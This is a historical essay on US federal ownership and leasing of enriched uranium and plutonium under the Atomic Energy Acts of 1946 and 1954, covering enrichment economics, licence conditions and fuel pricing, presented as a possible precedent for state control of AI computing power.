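# Government ownership of nuclear fuel in the United States, 1954 to 1964, and what it suggests about state control of AI computing power

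## Nuclear fuel and the government monopoly of 1946

From 1946 to 1964 the federal government owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the United States. Private companies could own nuclear power reactors from 1954, but they had to lease the fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran almost all nuclear activity. In August 1964 Congress ended compulsory government ownership but still required companies to hold a licence for any fuel they owned. The episode is a possible precedent for state control of AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them.

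A good deal of the law follows from the physics of the fuel.

### Uranium-235 and plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 per cent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. The two are almost identical chemically, but a uranium-235 nucleus readily splits, or fissions, when a neutron hits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another uranium-235 nucleus, a chain reaction continues. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself because it captures too many neutrons without splitting, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026).

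A power reactor holds the chain reaction at a steady rate and makes electricity from the heat. The light-water reactor, the type in every American nuclear power station today, uses ordinary water to slow its neutrons and cannot run on natural uranium, unlike a Canadian design that uses heavy water. Light-water fuel must be 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share above its natural level and leaves behind depleted uranium, or "tails", which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

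Bombs use the same isotope at a much higher concentration. Holdren puts the theoretical minimum for an explosive at about 20 per cent, though a bomb at that level would need an impractically large mass of uranium. Weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent. Governments therefore classify uranium below 20 per cent as low enriched and uranium above 20 per cent as highly enriched. *Uranium Production and Utilization*, a chapter of a Department of Energy report on highly enriched uranium, classes all highly enriched uranium as usable in weapons.

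Plutonium is very rare in nature, but reactors make it. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays in two steps to plutonium-239 over several days. Like uranium-235, plutonium-239 can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Some of it fissions in the reactor and adds to the heat, and the rest remains in the spent fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a chemical plant can separate them, which is called reprocessing. Anyone who runs a power reactor on low-enriched uranium therefore also produces a material that can be used in bombs.

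### Enrichment and the three government plants

Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 is much harder than separating plutonium from uranium, because it can't be done chemically and has to rely on a small difference in mass. The American plants used gaseous diffusion. Operators combined uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, heated it into a gas and pumped it against a barrier with millions of tiny holes. Molecules carrying the lighter uranium-235 move slightly faster and so pass through slightly more often, which leaves the gas on the far side a little richer in uranium-235. One pass through a barrier enriched the gas very little, so engineers linked thousands of these stages in a series called a cascade. At each stage, about half the gas went through to the next stage, and the other half went back to an earlier one.

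The industry measures this effort in separative work units, which represent the work needed to split a given amount of uranium into two streams, one richer in uranium-235 than the other. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, stressed in 1975 that the unit is not a quantity of material. The number of units needed depends on the uranium-235 concentrations in the feed, the product and the tails, not on the machinery.

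Holdren calculates that a plant needs 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and about 7.3 separative work units to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, leaving 0.3 per cent in the tails. A kilogram enriched to 93 per cent takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and about 202 units.

Power fuel is closer to bomb material than it looks from those numbers, because most of the enrichment work goes into the early stages, when the plant removes most of the uranium-238. By Holdren's arithmetic, enriching uranium to 5 per cent for reactor fuel takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. A large modern reactor needs about 146,000 units of enrichment a year, and the uranium for a simple gun-type bomb takes about 10,000. A plant big enough to fuel one such reactor could instead enrich the uranium for more than a dozen bombs a year. This is the physical reason for treating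 the plant as at least as sensitive as the material it produces.

The United States had three such plants: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which began operating in 1945, Paducah in Kentucky (1952) and Portsmouth in Ohio (1954). The wartime building at Oak Ridge was the prototype for the other two sites, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. At full production the AEC ran all three as one system. Paducah (1,760 stages) enriched uranium to only about 1 per cent and shipped it to Oak Ridge (5,104 stages) and Portsmouth (4,020 stages) for further enrichment. Together the plants could draw about 7,400 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of seven large power reactors, and few private firms could have considered building a system of that size.

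The government built these plants for weapons. The Army built Oak Ridge during the war to enrich uranium for the military. The Department of Energy, which later inherited Paducah and Portsmouth, says in *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* and in its account of Portsmouth that both were built for the weapons programme and that civilian fuel became a later purpose. But according to *Portsmouth Background*, a short history of the Ohio site, the AEC's expansion in the early 1950s was also meant to supply a growing nuclear power industry. That aim can hardly have mattered much at the time, since there was no such industry. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (1986), by the Department of Energy historians Holl, Anders and Buck, found that the country had no viable civilian power project even in 1954, and that virtually all its atomic resources went to defence between 1946 and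 1952.

### What Congress reserved to the state

The government had a monopoly on nuclear fuel before Congress made it law in 1946. The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb programme, employed nearly 150,000 people, cost about $2 billion and built the country's first significant enrichment plant, as the lawyer Charles Montange recounts in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986). Nobody else had such a plant, so Congress had no private nuclear fuel industry to expropriate when it legislated, although it promised "just compensation" to anyone who turned out to own some of the material.

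The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the whole atomic program from the Army to the AEC, a civilian agency with five members appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The AEC still had military priorities. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application, and the President decided at least once a year how much bomb material the AEC should make.

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the AEC. Congressional committees normally belong to one house, but this one served both, and every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1952 the committee also published a report, *Atomic Power and Private Enterprise*, which concluded that nuclear power would need administrative and financial arrangements that the 1946 Act did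 not allow. The committee then took the lead in drafting the replacement, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

In 1946 Congress made the Commission the owner of all "fissionable material", including any that anyone might produce in future. Under the law, "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material". The term covered plutonium, uranium enriched in uranium-235 and anything else the Commission judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. The 1954 Act renamed the category "special nuclear material" and listed uranium-233, another reactor-made isotope, by name.

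Congress also made the Commission the exclusive owner of every facility that could produce fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could run the government's plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspection and could not subcontract without permission.

This rule covered power reactors as well as enrichment, because a reactor forms plutonium, a fissionable material, as it runs. Congress barred the Commission from licensing any activity that produced fissionable material outside the Commission's own plants and the small research facilities. This in effect made private nuclear power stations illegal, although Congress did not mention them. Montange writes that under the 1946 Act private parties who wanted enriched material for generating electricity had to lease it from the AEC. This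 is misleading for the years before 1954, because no private party could lawfully have run a reactor that used it.

The government also controlled most technical information. Data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power counted as "restricted data" unless the Commission decided that it could safely be published. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Commission could not contract with or license a firm unless the firm agreed to withhold restricted data from employees until the FBI had investigated them and the Commission had cleared them. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, again with compensation.

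The Act regulated natural uranium and thorium, which it calls "source material", much more lightly. Private firms could mine and own them. Firms needed a licence to transfer or receive the material once mined, and the Commission could requisition supplies if it paid for them. Even so, Montange notes, the AEC was the mining industry's only customer, since only the government could own the enriched product.

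### Title, possession, licence and plant

The 1946 Act pulls apart four legal positions that ordinary speech runs together under "control".

Title is legal ownership. For fissionable material it belonged to the Commission alone, and no contract or licence could transfer it.

Possession means physically holding the material, and Congress permitted it widely. The Commission could distribute fissionable material, with or without charge, to laboratories for research and to hospitals for therapy, and Congress told it to supply enough for "widespread independent research". A university might keep enriched uranium for years without owning it. The Commission had to keep each applicant's share below the amount needed for a weapon, and to recall material from anyone who broke its safety standards or used the material for anything other than the stated purpose.

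The Act's section on the use of atomic energy required a licence for industrial use, but not for research or medical therapy. Before issuing a licence for any new kind of use, the Commission had to send a report through the President to Congress and then wait for ninety days of the session to pass. Licences ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could revoke them.

Who owns the plant is also a separate question. A contractor operating Oak Ridge handled government uranium in a government building and owned neither. Under the 1946 Act, a privately owned reactor could lawfully use government fuel only if it was a research reactor too small to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress extended this arrangement to power reactors in the 1954 Act.

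The 1946 Act gives a reason to distinguish ownership from control, because Congress used two methods in it. It controlled enriched uranium and plutonium through government ownership, and natural uranium by licensing private owners. Some of the resulting powers were nearly the same. The Commission had to refuse fissionable material to any person if it thought the distribution "inimical to the common defense and security", and it had to apply the same test before licensing anyone to receive natural uranium. Regardless of who owned the material, wilfully possessing fissionable material without authority could bring five years in prison, and wilfully transferring natural uranium without a licence could bring two.

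Government ownership did make one practical difference from the outset. When the Commission recalled fissionable material, it was taking back its own property, but it had to pay for uranium it requisitioned from a miner. It is harder to tell from the statute alone whether this mattered much once private companies were running reactors on government fuel.

What control did the government gain by owning the fuel, beyond what it had through licensing the people who held it? And does the answer apply to AI compute, where private companies already own the chips and data centres?

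## The 1954 Act: private reactors, government fuel

Neither the AEC nor most of the industry wanted the combination that Congress settled on in 1954, private reactors running on government fuel.

### The argument over who should own the fuel

By 1950, companies were pushing against the 1946 monopoly. That summer Charles Thomas of Monsanto, a chemical firm, proposed that his company build and run reactors at its own expense. The reactors would make electricity and plutonium, and Monsanto would sell the plutonium to the AEC for weapons to help cover the cost of the electricity, which was too expensive to compete by itself. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes similar proposals from Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical, Commonwealth Edison, and Bechtel with Pacific Gas and Electric. From January 1951 the AEC let such groups study its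 reactor data, but they still could not own a reactor. When the AEC funded a 60-megawatt power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1953, it had to keep ownership of the reactor, while the Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine and generating equipment.

By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) itself wanted to relax the government monopoly over producing and using fissionable material. Its *Statement on Proposed Changes in the Atomic Energy Act* proposed this after "more than six years of experience" with the 1946 Act. *Time* magazine reported that the AEC, under chairman Gordon Dean, had recommended letting private companies own reactors and "qualified companies" buy fissionable material. President Eisenhower and the National Security Council had approved the plan to end the monopoly, according to an April 1953 *New York Times* story relayed in *Power from the Atom* (Papers Past,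 New Zealand's newspaper archive).

The Joint Committee held a month of hearings that summer and heard more than fifty witnesses from 46 companies, organisations and agencies. Most of them said that nuclear power would need government help, particularly with research and investment. The industry wanted private ownership and public money for development, and Mazuzan and Walker conclude that it was not ready to bear the full cost itself.

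In February 1954 Eisenhower asked Congress to open nuclear power to private companies under "careful regulation", and the AEC sent two draft bills. Sterling Cole, the Joint Committee's chairman, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President too much unrestricted authority. His committee wrote its own bill, copying the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934. The committee's bill also required the government to own all fissionable material.

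At the hearings of May and June 1954, the AEC argued that continued government ownership of the fuel would be impractical once private companies owned the reactors. Industry generally agreed. The committee still insisted on government ownership because, according to Mazuzan and Walker, members sensed that Congress would never pass a bill allowing private ownership of enough material to make weapons.

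That is a judgement about votes, and it doesn't show that licensing would have failed. It also fits some fuels better than others. Nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further, so a committee worried only about weapons could have kept government title to plutonium and highly enriched uranium and allowed private ownership of the rest. But a single rule for all fuels was at least simple, and nobody in 1954 knew which reactors would succeed. The Detroit Edison and Dow group was working on a fast breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it burns, and the AEC's own small fast breeder ran on highly enriched uranium.

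The administration's budget office disliked the result for a different reason. Jones (1954), in *Budget Bureau Reviews the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, warned Eisenhower that the AEC would have to buy the plutonium that private reactors produced, possibly at great long-term cost. Jones still recommended approval, and Eisenhower signed the bill on 30 August.

### What Congress enacted

Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* with a list of findings. In section 2(h), it declared, without giving reasons, that federal title to all special nuclear material inside the country was "essential to the common defense and security."

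Congress did not need to own nuclear fuel to regulate it. One of the Act's findings does base regulation on ownership, since the government must regulate how others use property it makes available to them. But the next four rest on other grounds, including interstate commerce, defence and public health, and they covered natural uranium, which private firms could own. Congress also dropped ownership from its statement of purpose. In 1946 it had called for government control of the "production, ownership, and use" of fissionable material, but the 1954 version lists possession, use and production.

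Section 52 gave the United States "all rights, title, and interest" in special nuclear material, including any produced later. It made no exception for small quantities or low enrichment. A company that produced plutonium in its own reactor therefore never owned it, though the AEC had to pay the company a "fair price" for producing it.

Section 53 let the AEC license companies, universities and hospitals to hold the material. Congress told the AEC to set minimum criteria for these licenses based on the material's physical characteristics, quantity and intended use. The AEC could therefore match its licensing requirements to the risk, but the ownership rule applied equally to a trace of slightly enriched uranium and to enough plutonium for a bomb.

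Section 57 barred anyone without AEC authority from possessing or transferring special nuclear material belonging to the United States, or moving it between states. Private parties could not import or export it, and could produce it abroad only under an agreement with the country concerned or with the AEC's specific approval. Congress also kept the 1946 rule that the AEC could not supply anyone if it thought this would harm the country's defence.

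A licence did not guarantee a supply of fuel. Under section 41 the President still set the AEC's output each year, and how much of it the AEC could distribute at home and abroad. If researchers and companies asked for more than was available, the AEC had to favour the work most likely to contribute to basic research, peaceful uses or the country's economic and military strength. This gave the government a great deal of power over the pace of nuclear development, but it had that power because it was the only supplier, and the President could have capped sales in the same way if companies had been allowed to buy the fuel.

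Under Section 108, if Congress declared a war or national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, enter private plants, take back the fuel and order the reactors to run. It had to pay just compensation for any damage this caused, even though the government already owned the fuel.

### A commercial licence that nobody held

Congress created two kinds of reactor licence. The AEC could issue the commercial kind, under section 103, only after finding in writing that a type of reactor was developed enough to be of "practical value" for industry or commerce. These licences could last up to forty years and required extra procedures. The AEC had to notify the Attorney General, who advised on whether the licence would conflict with the antitrust laws. For a commercial power station, it also had to notify nearby utilities. If applicants for such stations were competing for a limited opportunity,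 it had to prefer plants in areas with expensive electricity and applications from public or cooperative bodies.

Section 104 covered medical therapy, research, and reactors meant to show that a design had practical value. Congress told the AEC to regulate research and development reactors as lightly as its defence and safety duties allowed.

The kind of licence also determined whether the AEC had to charge for fuel. The AEC had to make a "reasonable charge" for a commercial licensee's use of the material, and a further charge for whatever the reactor consumed. It could choose whether to charge research and development licensees, but it had to put its criteria for deciding in writing.

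The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) told Congress in its annual report for 1964 that it had never made a finding of practical value and so had never issued a commercial licence. Every licensed power reactor in the country was legally a research and development facility. That description was odd by December 1964, when the AEC issued a construction permit for Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt station in New Jersey. Its owner had chosen a nuclear plant because it considered nuclear power competitive with fossil fuel, and it planned to build the station without financial help from the AEC.

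In May 1964 two coal associations and the United Mine Workers petitioned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to declare that light-water reactors had practical value. According to the AEC, such a finding would in essence have ended direct federal financial assistance for new reactors of those types, which is presumably why the petitioners wanted it. The AEC scheduled a hearing for January 1965. Congress dropped the requirement for a finding in 1970, according to the legal database OpenJurist.

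Congress required the AEC to charge only certain reactor operators for fuel, and no such operators existed from 1954 to 1964. The AEC chose to impose any fuel charges that power companies paid during those years.

### Could a private company have enriched uranium?

Like the 1946 Act, section 41 made the AEC the "exclusive owner" of all production facilities except small research facilities. But it also exempted any facility that the AEC licensed under section 103 or 104.

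This exception covered more than reactors. Congress defined a production facility as equipment capable of producing special nuclear material in significant quantities, and defined "produce" to include making, refining or separating it. An enrichment plant fits that definition, so the AEC could legally license a private one. A January 1957 speech published by the Department of Justice (1957) also described the Act, in general terms, as permitting private ownership of "production and utilization facilities". Congress told the AEC to set prices for its own processing services that would not discourage "sources of supply independent of the Commission".

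Secrecy and cost are the obvious reasons private companies left enrichment to the government. Information about producing special nuclear material was still restricted data. A newcomer would also have had to finance a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge or Paducah and compete with the government's three plants. The companies that approached the AEC in the early 1950s asked to build reactors, and none of the proposals that Mazuzan and Walker describe was for an enrichment plant.

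The statute's ownership rule also discouraged private enrichment. A company could have bought and owned natural uranium, but once its plant had enriched the uranium, the product would have belonged to the United States. The company could not have sold it to a utility. It could only have collected a "fair price" from the AEC, which set that price, could guarantee it for no more than seven years, and ran the rival plants. Secrecy and cost were probably enough to keep companies out in the 1950s, but even a company with the technology and the money would have had little reason to build an enrichment plant.

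### The eight licence conditions

Congress attached eight conditions to every licence to hold special nuclear material. Most of them did not need government title.

1. *Title stays with the United States at all times.* This is the only condition that is impossible without government ownership.

2. *The licensee has no right to the material except as the licence defines it.* Government title made this easy, because an owner keeps whatever it has not granted. A private owner starts with the ordinary rights to use, sell and pledge property, and the AEC would have had to restrict those rights by regulation.

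3. *Nobody may transfer the licence, or any right under it, in violation of the Act.* This restricts the licence, so it works the same way whoever owns the fuel.

4. *The government may recapture the material under section 108.* Congress gave the AEC power in the same section to order the operation of privately owned reactors, so it clearly didn't think it had to own something before taking control of it. Title mainly affected the price, as it had under the 1946 Act.

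5. *Licensees may use the material in a reactor or production plant only as the Act permits.* A licence could impose this on an owner as easily as on a borrower.

6. *The AEC must distribute material on terms that prevent any user from building an atomic weapon.* The AEC could meet this condition by limiting how much each user held and in what form. It could have written the same limits into a sale, and a buyer would still have needed permission to acquire more from someone else across state lines.

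7. *Distribution must follow the AEC's safety standards.* Congress gave the AEC power to set standards for natural uranium as well, which private firms owned.

8. *The licensee must protect the government from liability for damage caused by the material.* A licence could require this without title. If anything, government ownership made the condition more necessary, because an injured person might sue the owner. Congress qualified it in 1957, when it provided for indemnities and a limit on liability.

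The notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress deleted the first condition when it ended compulsory ownership in 1964. It kept the other seven.

The AEC's power to supervise did not depend on owning the fuel either. Under section 161 it could demand records and reports, inspect licensed activities and issue rules to guard against the loss or diversion of special nuclear material. Its powers to inspect and demand records also covered licensees who held natural uranium.

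Congress wrote a workable alternative to government ownership into the same Act, in its rules for by-product material. This term covers the radioactive substances, other than special nuclear material, that reactors and similar processes create. The AEC could sell, lend or lease by-product material, and private parties could own it under licence, but Congress ordered the AEC to recall it from any licensee who broke the safety standards or used it for an unapproved purpose. These rules show that private ownership and a government power of recall could coexist in law. They don't prove that Congress should have treated plutonium the same way, because by-product material can't fuel a bomb.

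### What title added

Government title still had some legal effects that a licence would not have produced automatically.

Government ownership had its clearest advantage when a licensee lost its licence. The AEC could then "immediately retake possession" of the fuel, and in cases of extreme importance to defence or safety it could recapture fuel before the usual administrative procedures. Congress required compensation in such a case for the use of the reactor, but not for the fuel. If the fuel had been privately owned, the government would probably have had to pay for it, as with uranium requisitioned from miners, or at least argue in court about whether it owed anything. How much this advantage mattered depends on how often the AEC expected to seize fuel from electricity companies, which had strong reasons to keep their licences.

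Government ownership also affected what the main offence covered. Section 57 banned the unauthorised possession of special nuclear material "which is the property of the United States". The government owned all such material, so the ban covered all of it. If Congress had allowed private ownership without changing those words, that part of the ban would not have covered privately owned plutonium, although the rule against moving it between states would still have applied. Congress could have closed that gap by banning unlicensed possession without mentioning ownership, as it did for by-product material.

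Government ownership of the fuel also affected creditors. With the AEC's consent, a power company could mortgage its reactor, and the lender could enforce the mortgage subject to the AEC's rules. But the company could not mortgage the government's fuel, so a lender to a failing utility had no claim on the uranium in the core. If the fuel had been privately owned, the AEC would have had to rely on its control over transfers to decide who received it.

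Finally, title made new plutonium government property from the moment it formed, so the AEC did not have to negotiate for it or outbid another buyer. A licence requiring the operator to sell only to the AEC could have had much the same result, but the AEC would then have had to enforce a contract. Under the 1954 Act, it only had to collect its property and pay the operator.

These advantages concern money and how easily the government could recover material it already knew about. They gave it no extra power to locate the material.

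### Fuel abroad

Under Section 2(h), government title was essential only "while such special nuclear material is within the United States". The limit mattered because Congress was also preparing to allow exports. The 1946 Act had banned transferring fissionable material to foreign governments. In its statement on proposed changes, the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for power to supply those governments, partly as leverage in bargaining for uranium.

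Congress agreed, but required a foreign government to sign an "agreement for cooperation" first. In it, the government guaranteed that it would maintain security safeguards, would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, and would not pass it to unauthorised persons or, unless the agreement allowed it, beyond its own jurisdiction. The President had to determine in writing that the agreement would not create an unreasonable risk to American security. The agreement then went to the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session before taking effect.

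In a later determination under section 41, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the President released about 30 tonnes of uranium-235 for use in the United States and nearly as much for use abroad. American licensees could obtain their share "through lease", while foreign governments and groups of nations could obtain theirs "through sale or lease" and so could own the fuel they bought.

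An American utility therefore could not own enriched uranium, although the government of a friendly country could buy it. There was some reason to treat them differently, since a foreign state had made formal promises to the United States, and American officials could hardly enforce property rights inside another country's reactor as they could at home. But distance also made exported fuel harder to inspect or recover. If Congress was willing to rely on guarantees and safeguards abroad, it is hard to see why defence required government title in Pennsylvania, where the AEC could inspect the plant, revoke the licence and take the fuel away.

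## How the fuel lease worked, and what the government paid for plutonium

In the 1950s, American power companies leased their nuclear fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A company paid rent on the uranium, paid for whatever its reactor used up, returned the rest, and received a credit for the plutonium that had formed. The AEC could lend only what the President had released for civilian use.

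### The President's releases

On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower released 40,000 kilograms of uranium-235, half for the United States and half for friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) valued the uranium at a billion dollars and expected it to start nuclear power programmes with a total capacity of several million kilowatts. The 40,000-kilogram figure covers only the uranium-235, so the release could have amounted to hundreds of tonnes of low-enriched fuel.

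Presidents raised the totals as companies and foreign governments planned more reactors. The total rose to 100,000 kilograms in July 1957, according to the White House's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*. Kennedy (1961) doubled the domestic share in *Statement by the President on Making Additional Uranium-235 Available*. The White House's *Statement by the President Announcing an Increase in Enriched Uranium*, issued later under Lyndon Johnson, gives the figures for July 1963.

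| Date of release | Running total for use at home (kg of uranium-235) | Running total for use abroad (kg of uranium-235) |
|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | 20,000 | 20,200 |
| July 1957 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| September 1961 | 100,000 | 65,000 |
| July 1963 | 200,000 | 150,000 |

These totals were ceilings on what the AEC could promise, and the government kept much of the uranium for years. Glenn Seaborg, Johnson's AEC chairman, explained in a note to the later White House statement that a reactor's allocation covered its first load, everything it would burn during its licence, and the material tied up in fuel factories, cooling ponds and reprocessing plants. The AEC subtracted any uranium-235 that came back. A single project might take several decades to draw its full allocation.

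The releases therefore mattered mainly as a promise of supply. A utility could hardly raise money for a reactor if its only possible supplier might run out of fuel or decide to keep it for bombs. Kennedy said that the enrichment plants could already meet all foreseeable civilian and military needs, so scarcity doesn't explain why there were still ceilings by 1961.

### What the uranium cost

In August 1955 the AEC announced a price of $25 per gram of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20 per cent. It applied to fuel leased for foreign research reactors, in transactions that were mostly limited to six kilograms of uranium-235. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) replaced it in November 1956 with a schedule covering every level of enrichment, for customers at home and abroad. These are some of the entries:

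| Uranium-235 share | Dollars per kilogram of uranium | Dollars per gram of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72% | 40.50 | 5.62 |
| 1.5% | 145.50 | 9.70 |
| 3% | 375.50 | 12.52 |
| 5% | 698.25 | 13.96 |
| 20% | 3,223.00 | 16.12 |
| 90% | 15,361.00 | 17.07 |

The prices followed the separative work required, most of which goes into the early stages of enrichment. The price per gram more than doubled between 0.72 and 3 per cent enrichment, but rose by only 6 per cent between 20 and 90 per cent enrichment.

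The fall from $25 to about $16 overstates the price cut a little. The older price was for uranium metal, while the new one was for uranium hexafluoride as it left the enrichment plant, which the customer now paid to convert. But the fall was almost $1,800 per kilogram of uranium. A few years later, the AEC assumed in its cost studies that turning a kilogram of low-enriched uranium into finished power-reactor fuel would cost only $110 to $140. Small batches of 20 per cent uranium need more careful handling, but conversion probably explains only a small part of the fall.

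The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) mentioned savings from preparing larger quantities. Another possible reason appears in the minutes of an AEC meeting on reactor fuel. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, pointed out that the 1955 prices were based on estimates of what the enrichment plants would cost to run once the AEC had finished expanding them, and that actual costs might be lower.

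At the same meeting an official explained that the AEC would count reactor fuel against the 20,000 kilograms released for domestic use by working out the equivalent amount of weapons-grade uranium. The White House seems to have valued the uranium in a similar way in 1957, when it put 100,000 kilograms at about $1.7 billion, or $17 a gram, the AEC's price for highly enriched uranium. Fuel enriched to 3 per cent would have come to about $1.25 billion. At least for accounting purposes, officials still thought of civilian fuel as taken from the weapons supply.

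### From the enrichment plant to the reactor

A company needed both a licence and a lease before it could take delivery of fuel. One *Special Nuclear Material License* from the Atomic Energy Commission, valid until September 1962, covered uranium enriched to 5 per cent. The holder could use the uranium only for the stated purpose and at the stated place, and could transfer it only to someone authorised to receive it.

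The AEC also issued these licences for very small amounts. In the second half of 1956, Yale got one for 80 grams of plutonium in neutron sources for teaching, and the Air Force Institute of Technology got one for 0.024 milligrams.

The lease covered payment, quality and return. McAlduff (1963), the AEC official in charge of leasing, wrote in *Discussion of the New Special Nuclear Material Lease Agreement* that all the standard leases expired on 30 June 1963. The common date let the AEC revise the terms for all its customers at once. The AEC could change prices even more easily, by publishing a new schedule.

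At the November 1956 prices, 10,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3 per cent, containing 300 kilograms of uranium-235, was worth $3,755,000. The AEC supplied it as uranium hexafluoride, which water-cooled reactors cannot use. A chemical company had to turn it into uranium dioxide, a ceramic, and a fabricator then pressed the ceramic into pellets and sealed them in metal tubes. Mallinckrodt, for example, held a licence to do the chemical step at Hematite, Missouri, and Westinghouse had one to make fuel at Forest Hills, Pennsylvania. Government uranium therefore passed through several private factories, each of which needed its own licence, before it reached a reactor.

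The reactor operator paid for this work. Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm, estimated power costs for the AEC in *Power Cost Normalization Studies* (1960). It used fabrication costs of $110 a kilogram with stainless steel tubes and $140 with tubes of Zircaloy, a zirconium alloy. At those rates, the batch would have cost $1.1 million or $1.4 million to fabricate.

Rent was due even while the fuel was still in the factory. In 1959 Sargent & Lundy used a charge of 4 per cent a year, following AEC ground rules. By January 1963 the rate was 4.75 per cent, according to *The Effects of Changing Economic Conditions on Fuel Cycle Costs* (Benedict, Fenech and Richardson, 1963), a study by nuclear engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At 4 per cent, the batch cost about $150,000 a year to rent when new. The rent fell as the operator paid for the uranium-235 it had used up.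 The AEC could also charge no rent, because every licensed power reactor was legally a research and development facility.

*Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 1970) contains the terms of a later lease to the Japanese government. The American leases of the 1950s may have differed in detail. The United States kept title to the material throughout. If the AEC delivered uranium that did not meet its specifications, it had to replace the uranium and pay for shipping, but owed nothing else. Japan had to record where the material was, how much it had used and every movement, count its stock at least once a year, and let the AEC check the stock and take samples. The AEC could end the lease if Japan broke the terms and didn't correct the breach within thirty days of a written notice.

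The AEC could already impose most of these duties on American licensees under the 1954 Act. Including them in a contract let it enforce them as the fuel's owner as well as a regulator.

### Return and final settlement

Spent fuel is too hot and radioactive to handle immediately, so operators left it to cool for three or four months before shipping it for reprocessing. In 1956 the AEC invited private companies to take up reprocessing, but early in 1963 power companies were still estimating their costs from the AEC's terms.

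The AEC calculated its price from an "assumed plant" that could process 1,000 kilograms a day at a daily charge of $17,100, with eight extra days for each batch. Benedict and colleagues give the formula. For a batch of *W* kilograms, the price was:

Total charge = $17,100 × (8 + *W* / 1,000)

The example batch would have taken 18 days and cost $307,800, or about $31 a kilogram. A batch of 1,000 kilograms would have cost $154 a kilogram. Operators of small reactors therefore had a strong reason to save up their spent fuel, although they kept paying rent while they waited.

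After reprocessing, the uranium was converted back into hexafluoride and returned to the AEC. Suppose 9,700 kilograms of the original 10,000 came back, now with 1.5 per cent uranium-235. At 1956 prices, this would have been worth about $1.41 million. The AEC would have billed the operator about $2.34 million for the loss in value. This consumption charge would have been several times the rent over a few years.

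The charge covered both the uranium-235 that was gone and the lower value of what remained. The reactor and the factories had used up or lost 154.5 kilograms, worth about $1.93 million at the original price of $12.52 per gram. The other 145.5 kilograms were now in less enriched uranium, where a gram was worth $9.70. The operator paid about $410,000 for that dilution, since the AEC would have to do the separative work again.

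The Japanese lease defined consumption more broadly. It included burnup, losses, uranium that nobody could recover economically and "material unaccounted for", which Japan would have had to pay for at the same rate as uranium that had made electricity. A private owner who lost uranium would also have lost its value, so this charge doesn't show that leasing made companies more careful.

The AEC was strict about the form of the material it took back. Under the Japanese lease, if the uranium did not meet specifications and the AEC declined to reprocess it, the lessee had to pay its full value plus a charge for handling or disposal. If the AEC agreed to process it, the lessee kept paying rent until the work was done. Benedict and colleagues allowed for carrying charges on uranium for roughly half a year after it left the reactor, plus the time it spent in reprocessing.

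### The only buyer of plutonium

Section 56 of the 1954 Act governed the "fair price" that the government paid operators for producing its plutonium. Congress told the AEC to base this price on the plutonium's value "for its intended use by the United States". The AEC could also give some weight to the cost of production if it thought that equitable. It had to offer every licensed producer of the same material the same price.

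The AEC could justify quite different prices for the same gram of plutonium, depending on its "intended use." A government that wanted plutonium for bombs might reasonably pay up to what it cost to make more in its own military reactors. As reactor fuel, plutonium was worth only as much as the enriched uranium it could replace.

In November 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission offered foreign operators $12 a gram for plutonium metal made from American fuel, and promised to use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes. It described $12 as the metal's estimated value as fuel. Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium cost about $17 a gram at the time. The $12 estimate depended partly on future technology, since researchers were still looking for a practical way to use plutonium as fuel.

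The peaceful-use promise covered an amount of plutonium, not particular atoms. If foreign plutonium was mixed with American plutonium during reprocessing, the United States would set aside an equal amount of its own for peaceful purposes. This ensured that no more than the permitted amount of the combined stock went into weapons, but the government could still use the foreign plutonium itself in a bomb.

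The AEC guaranteed American operators a separate set of prices from July 1955 to June 1962, and kept these prices secret. In the first half of 1956 it disclosed its plutonium price to holders of permits for classified information. It had issued 912 of these permits by June. A company with a permit could learn what the AEC would pay for the plutonium its power station produced, but could not show the figure to an investor who lacked clearance.

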